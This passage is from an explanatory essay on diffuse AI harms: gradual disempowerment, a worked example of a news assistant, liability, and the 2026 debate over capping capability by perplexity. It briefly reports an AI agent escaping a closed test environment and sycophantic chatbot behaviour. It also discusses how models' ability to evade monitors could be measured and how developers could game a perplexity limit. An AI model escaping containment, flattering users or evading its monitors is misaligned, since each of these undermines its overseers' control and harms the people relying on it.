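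Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would be hard to find anyone who could prove a personal loss. A graduate who doesn't get an interview can't know whether the firm would have advertised another post if chatbots didn't exist. The firm's only decision about AI may have been to let its existing staff use a tool that helped them finish sooner.

### How small harms might become a catastrophe

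Most accounts of human extinction from AI involve a sudden event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slower route, called accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

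According to the theory, a first disturbance spreads because economic, political and military systems depend on one another, and it grows as it spreads. Eventually the whole system crosses a threshold beyond which even a modest shock can cause collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals attack power grids through networks of household devices.

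The 2040 story is a thought experiment, though some parts of it already exist, including convincing forgeries and AI-assisted fraud. Cascades also happen in other settings, as when one failed power station overloads the next. But nobody has shown that AI has made society as a whole less able to absorb shocks. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to estimate the threshold, and without an estimate, a regulator can't tell how much accumulated damage would be too much.

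*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes more specifically how people might lose control without any takeover. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere, and a state funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

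If AI did most of the work, these forms of pressure would weaken. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. People might live well for a time on benefits or investments, while having less and less say over what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Voters could try to stop this, but the companies that profited from it would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Some of these steps are supported by much more evidence than others.

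| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI replaces human work | Early and mixed, as in the three studies of young workers |
| People's incomes and bargaining power fall as a result | Economic theory supports it if AI can do nearly every job, but it has not happened on a large scale |
| Governments that need people less serve them less | Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, and political scientists dispute what they show |
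| Losses in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another | Plausible argument, with no direct test for AI |
| The loss of control becomes permanent | Argument only |

This outcome could occur even if no model were dangerous and every system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

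Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice when their position is deteriorating, and they organise, strike, vote and sometimes riot. A forecast in which society moves towards disaster without serious opposition is hard to reconcile with history. Jedlička expects the struggle to begin before AI can replace everyone, because people react to what they think is coming.

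This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the natural end of current trends, but it is less reassuring than it is strong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance depends on power that people might be losing at the time. A general strike, for example, is much less effective if machines can keep the factories running. Jedlička also expects conflict rather than a smooth correction, and a violent conflict over AI could itself be a disaster.

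### What the MIT survey adds

The MIT expert survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few attempts to quantify these harms alongside more familiar ones. In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert estimated the severity of harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels. They did this first assuming that nobody adds safeguards, then assuming that governments and companies adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

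Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with safeguards. Two of them, dangerous capabilities (12 per cent) and weapons and cyberattacks, are familiar subjects of developers' safety policies. The other three are largely diffuse: environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and the centralisation of power (11 per cent). By contrast, safeguards lowered the estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and for competition between developers from 16.6 to 7 per cent.

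Safeguards may work badly against diffuse harm, and several experts did describe inequality and concentrated power as self-reinforcing, but the estimates don't establish that safeguards are less effective there. Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks with the highest starting estimates also had the most room to fall. They also described the safeguards only briefly, so one expert may have imagined better laboratory security while another imagined a new tax system.

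The survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, is a bigger problem because it is so low. A loss of less than 1 per cent of one year's American wages would exceed it, so the chance of anything resembling Kasirzadeh's collapse could be lower than the 11 per cent estimated for a catastrophe from unemployment. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts underestimate the risk from gradual social change, because they can picture an attack more easily.

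The panel wasn't a random sample of experts. Some participants nominated themselves, and 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. People who study a danger may be unusually worried about it, and subject experts tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records. The survey is still reasonable evidence that many specialists take diffuse harms as seriously as weapons.

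### Can deployment rules catch them?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff looks the same to a model whether the sender works in marketing or is planning a fraud. Making the model safer is therefore of limited use on its own, and much of the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters.

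They develop the broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that deployment is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. An AI tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make institutions cautious, and regulators of medical devices and other risky products add checks. They expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, which would give people time to adapt.

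The best support for that forecast is the gap between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old. Abdulhai and colleagues estimate that over a billion people use language models each week, and the range of written opinion could narrow without companies first redesigning their factories.

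Narayanan and Kapoor are right that testing a model on its own can't establish whether its use will be safe. Diffuse harm is a good example, since examining a model can't reveal that ten employers will use it to screen the same applicants. Even *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper that takes gradual loss of control seriously, places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

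But checking each deployment separately can fail in the same way as checking each model. The ten employers could all pass an audit for accuracy, and so could the two petrol stations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a case that needed a broader safeguard. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. These limit what all the trading programs can do together, so no one has to decide which one was at fault.

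Regulators could design that rule because the crash was sudden, everyone saw it, and prices were already on record. A slow fall in the number of first jobs, or in the range of opinions people express in writing, gives no such signal. The Canadian and American statisticians do not yet agree on whether the number of first jobs has begun to fall.

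## Can the criteria be made to work for such harms?

Suppose a billion people use an AI assistant to answer questions about local affairs, and it saves each of them time worth $100 a year. But they then read the local newspaper less, so papers lose income and dismiss reporters, and fewer people check how councils spend money. Suppose the extra waste and corruption cost each of the world's 8 billion people $30 a year, whether or not they use the assistant. The figures are invented, but there is some evidence for the last step. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, found that American local governments paid more to borrow after newspapers in their area closed.

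The assistant's benefits come to $100 billion a year and its harms to $240 billion. Each of its 1 billion users is $70 better off overall, and each of the other 7 billion people loses $30. One person's use does $240 of harm, but this is spread across 8 billion people, so each loses three millionths of a cent, which is too little to notice.

### Running the assistant through each criterion

Part of this harm is added. If the assistant named its sources and sent some readers to them, newspapers might recover a third of their losses with little inconvenience to users, and the developer ought to make that change. The remaining $20 per person is inherent, because someone who already has the answer has little reason to open the article. Separating added from inherent harm helps the developer find an easy fix, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining harm is acceptable. Somebody also has to notice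 the problem, which would have been hard when the assistant had only 10,000 users and the loss to each person would have been three hundredths of a cent a year.

Cost-benefit analysis works well if the figures are known, because it counts losses however thinly they are spread. It rejects the assistant, whose harm exceeds its benefits by $140 billion. But an analyst who treated any effect below one cent as zero would do so a billion times and approve the assistant. A small error in the estimated loss could also reverse the result. The benefits exceed the harm if each person loses less than $12.50 a year, and no economist could say before release whether the loss would be $10 or $15.

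A risk threshold limits how probable an event may be, but the harm in this example is a near-certain decline over several years rather than a single event. A regulator could instead limit the amount of damage, as environmental agencies limit soot in the air. Reporters are easy to count, but papers were dismissing them long before chatbots, so the count alone would not show how much damage chatbots had caused. A limit of $5 per person per year for each developer would also allow ten developers to cost everyone $3 each, or $30 in total. A capability threshold would not help either, since summarising council news is not a dangerous ability.

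A comparison with a moving baseline would miss the harm almost completely. If the assistant reached its full effect over ten releases, each release would add only $3 to everyone's losses. If rivals would otherwise take the same readers, the developer could report a marginal risk near zero, and so could every rival. A fixed baseline, such as the number of reporters in 2022, would capture the total harm, though somebody would have to estimate how many of those reporters would have lost their jobs anyway.

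Users would gladly consent to the assistant, but they can't consent for the 7 billion people who don't use it. Even if everyone on Earth signed up, their consent would prove little. The figures below show this, assuming that the harm grows in proportion to the number of users.

| Users | Yearly loss to every person | Net result for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $30 | $70 gain |
| 2 billion | $60 | $40 gain |
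| 4 billion | $120 | $20 loss |
| 8 billion | $240 | $140 loss |

With 8 billion users, everyone is $140 a year worse off than if the assistant had never existed. Yet anyone who gave it up would lose $100 and save three millionths of a cent, so everyone has a reason to keep using it. Asking people individually whether they would give it up therefore gives the wrong answer, but a vote could give the right one because each voter would be choosing for everybody.

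Scanlon's test, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a policy, compares one person's complaint with another's. A non-user can complain of losing $30, but each of the billion users would be $70 worse off if the developer withdrew the assistant. Because the test does not add complaints together, the users' larger individual complaint prevails, even though non-users lose more in total than users gain. Hansson's requirement that a risk belong to a fair system that benefits the person exposed gives a more sensible result, because the 7 billion non-users get nothing from the assistant and compensating them would cost $210 billion, more than twice what it is worth to its users. But applying his requirement still involves estimating the $30 loss to each non-user.

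### When no single contribution seems to matter

A user might reply that three millionths of a cent is no harm at all. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this excuse with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the victim's pain too little to notice, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

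Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" acted as wrongly as before. He held that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The assistant's users are less blameworthy than the torturers, since they mean no harm and get something useful, but they have the same excuse that each act has only a tiny effect.

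Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that a large harm cannot consist entirely of acts that make no difference. If a victim says he feels fine at the start and is in agony at the end, his answer must change at some particular turn of the switch. Nobody knows which, so each turn has a small chance of making a difference. Suppose a newspaper dismisses one reporter for every 1,000 subscribers it loses. Someone who cancels has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a dismissal, so the expected loss is a thousandth of a job, the same as if everyone had an equal share in the harm.

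Julia Nefsky's reply to Kagan, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), rejects the inference that if the victim's answer changes, the amount of pain he feels must have changed too. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet the whole heap can be removed grain by grain. Pain may be vague in the same way. The victim has to start saying "worse" at some point, but the turn just before he does need not have hurt him more than any other.

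The averaging can also fail where there are sharp steps. Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, points out that real supply chains contain slack. If a newspaper's owner covers its losses until half the subscribers have left, the first person to cancel has almost no chance of causing a layoff. Kagan's reasoning still seems right for someone who has no idea how close the paper is to its next layoff. It is less convincing when a skill, such as checking where a claim came from, weakens gradually, because there may be no steps at all.

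Nefsky later offered a different reason to act. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without changing it, as long as the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. For example, a subscriber can help keep a newspaper alive while it might still close for lack of subscribers. This is a good answer to someone who thinks subscribing is pointless, but it doesn't establish how strong the reason is, so a user can't rely on it to decide whether to give up a service worth $100.

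### Does the developer escape the puzzle?

A developer can't claim that its contribution to the harm is too small to count, because it decides for all its users at once. If it withdraws the assistant or changes how it treats newspapers, the difference is worth billions of dollars. Even a change to the layout of answers costs the world $240 million a year if it makes the harm 0.1 per cent worse.

Competition gives a developer another excuse. Suppose five developers offer equally good assistants, and the users of any assistant that closes would move to the other four. Each developer can truthfully say that closing its own would save no reporters. Its contribution is large but replaceable, like that of each mine owner in the asbestos case. Parfit's idea of judging a set of acts together helps here, because the five companies jointly cause the harm and could prevent it by acting together. Unlike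 a billion users, they can also negotiate with one another, though they may need permission under competition law.

Responsibility is also blurred inside each company. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. At the developer, one team writes the summaries, another measures how long users stay, and managers set the targets. Outside the developer, newspaper owners choose whom to dismiss, and everyone involved may have done their own job reasonably well.

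Thompson thought that officials remained responsible for what they personally contributed, even when they acted as part of an organisation. In later work he wanted organisations to make particular people responsible for finding faults in how they operate. A developer could likewise make one executive answerable for effects that no product team is responsible for, but that executive would control only one of the five assistants.

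### A budget for the whole industry

A regulator could limit the total and then divide it among developers. In 1990 the US Congress did this for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, by capping the total emissions of power stations. Each station needed allowances for what it emitted, and companies that cut their emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances. An AI regulator might cap the yearly probability of a catastrophe, or the share of newspaper visits that assistants may replace. A new developer would then have to buy part of the existing allowance, so the total would not grow with the number of companies.

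AI risks have no common unit comparable to a tonne of sulphur dioxide. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks, and that the criteria for accepting the total risk are often absent or implicit. The risks include economic damage from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, discrimination and the erosion of trust, which may not be measurable on one scale. Risk managers sometimes add up weighted scores, or accept one risk if they have reduced another by at least as much, but it is unclear how many lost reporters would balance a lower chance of a pandemic. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

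Some harms can't be divided fairly even with perfect measurement. The pricing programs at two competing German petrol stations raised margins only when both stations used them, so any division of the harm between them is arbitrary. Shared budgets are promising where regulators can count one thing, such as displaced newspaper visits, but much less so for AI risk as a whole.

### Release as a social experiment

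Because nobody can predict how a new technology will change society, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats its introduction as an experiment on the public. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) adapts the ethics of medical research into 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment. Several of them are difficult for the assistant to meet.

| Condition | The news assistant |
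|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the effects | Met, since a laboratory can't show what happens to newspapers |
| Someone monitors the effects | Partly met, because the developer sees how people use the assistant but not how councils behave |
| The experimenters can stop, and are willing to | Possible for a hosted service, impossible for open weights |
| They scale up deliberately | Possible, but rivals may take the market |
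| A democratically legitimate body approves | Not normally required by law |
| The people exposed can withdraw | Users can, but their neighbours can't |
| Harm is reversible, or they compensate for it | Doubtful, since closed newspapers rarely reopen |

A deliberate expansion could provide the estimates that the other criteria lack. The developer could release the assistant in some towns and hold it back in others. Suppose the assistant causes towns to lose 3 per cent of their reporters in a year, and that the yearly change in the number of reporters normally has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across towns. Researchers would need about 16 × (15/3)², or 400, towns in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, by a standard rule of thumb. A company with a billion users could easily find 800 towns.

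Keeping the two groups separate would be harder. One company may own papers in both, and people in towns without the assistant could use a rival's. One year's results would also show little of a decline that takes ten years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

The most serious objection is that the experiment may reveal a harm only after it is too late to reverse. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days and gave users the old model back. But if a developer withdrew the news assistant after five years, many reporters would have found other work, and people who had stopped paying for news might not start again. Such an experiment is still better than an ordinary release, which carries the same risk and usually has no comparison group.

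### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts could do more about harms whose victims can't be identified. If flattering chatbots cause 1,000 of the 31,000 psychosis cases among their users each year, each patient has about a 3 per cent chance of being one of the 1,000. Courts normally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so every patient would lose. Under proportional liability, each would receive one thirty-first of the damages. If a case is worth $1 million, each patient would get about $32,000 and the developers would pay $1 billion in total, which is the value of the harm they caused.

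The Supreme Court of California took a step in this direction in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Daughters of women who had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not prove which of its many manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That solves the problem of the five competing assistants, but the daughters knew that the drug had injured them, and people harmed by an assistant may not know what harmed them.

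Compulsory insurance would ensure that a developer could pay for harm it caused, and insurers could charge careless developers more. In the United States, if a nuclear accident exhausts the responsible operator's insurance, every reactor operator must contribute to a shared fund, which gives each an interest in the others' safety. Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for the risk of such a disaster earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that they ran that risk.

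But insurers base prices on the claims they expect, and nobody is likely to win a claim for a share of a newspaper's decline. A government could impose a levy instead. If the assistant costs everyone $30 a year, the right levy is $240 per user, and the service would close because users value it at only $100. If the true cost is $10 each, the right levy is $80, and the service should survive. A wrong estimate could therefore close a useful service or keep a harmful one open.

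### Strengthening society instead

A government could also leave the assistant alone and repair the damage, for example by paying for court and council reporters. It wouldn't have to prove which company had caused the decline, and the reporters would be just as useful if the cause were an open-weight or foreign model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) predicts that such measures will become more important as more developers can build advanced systems, because controlling them all will be less feasible.

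If $40 billion a year restored all the lost scrutiny, the assistant would still be worth having, with a net benefit of $60 billion a year. But if taxpayers paid the $40 billion, the people exposed to the harm would be paying for their own protection while the developer kept its profits. A charge of $40 per user would be fairer, and most users would presumably accept it for a service worth $100.

Money may not be enough, though. Reporters whose salaries come from the council may be slow to investigate it, so the fund would need to be independent. More generally, a society needs working institutions to repair damaged ones. If diffuse harm has already weakened the press and the legislature, they will be less able to notice the problem and agree on a remedy.

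### Limiting what models can do at all

Each of these repairs depends on someone identifying a use or a harm. A limit on how capable models may become overall avoids the need to predict what people will do with them.

OpenAI proposed such limits at the end of November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argue there that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on a series of limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

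OpenAI wants the limits to be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh for an opening proposal, but he has a point, because if the companies decide among themselves when safeguards are good enough, they can loosen the limits whenever it suits them all.

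### Perplexity as the yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results, such as correct answers and working code. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Testers give the pretrained model some text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

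log-perplexity = average of −log p

This is the logarithm of the model's perplexity, and a lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

The idea comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. OpenAI also published the log-perplexity scores of its own models for the first time. They run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting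 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. A model at 0.8 would fall to 0.7 in about eight months at the recent rate, or four and a half years at the earlier one. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

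The recent acceleration may be smaller than it looks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be a quirk of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Pachocki's limit is a threshold for general capability, and a developer could apply it without estimating the probability of any disaster. That is convenient because such estimates are poor, but without them the developer has little basis for choosing a limit of 0.70 over 0.75. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

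### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the data, publishes Anthropic's own curve and offers to work on shared measures, but finds three drawbacks in using this score as a limit, mainly that the score does not account for reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability.

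| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also improved from 130 to 140 with almost no change in perplexity. A model with a good perplexity score is at least fairly capable, but one with a mediocre score may also be capable.

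Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. As 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains, a developer could change its training so that the score gets worse while the model stays just as capable, avoiding the limit while giving up almost nothing. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

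The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's further point that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. Capabilities might then jump when the limit rose.

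Comparing perplexity between companies also requires some care, because their models may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4, but if the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Testers can correct for this by measuring per character instead, provided everyone uses the same text.

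Kaplan would keep perplexity but combine it with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. This is clearly better, because a developer would have to manipulate several measures at once, and testing whether a model can evade its monitors bears much more directly on the danger that worries Pachocki than perplexity does.

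Another option is to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Companies would be tempted to relabel that work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything an AI company does would be simpler, but would also restrict safety research.

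Unlike a cap on each training run, a cap on a company's total spending would also slow the experiments it uses to find better methods. The cap on each run would become less restrictive as those methods improved. Most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 calculations, according to Faisal, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

None of these limits would save the newspapers, because an assistant can already summarise a council meeting. Even if every developer stopped improving its models, the assistant could still grow from 1 billion users to 8 billion, and the loss to each person would rise from $30 to $240.

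A limit on general capability is better suited to gradual disempowerment, since people would lose most of their bargaining power only if AI could do nearly every job. It would slow disempowerment without anyone having to predict which jobs would go first, and would give workers and voters more time to organise while employers and governments still needed them. But it would also delay uses that almost nobody opposes, such as drug discovery, and some patients would die waiting for new drugs.
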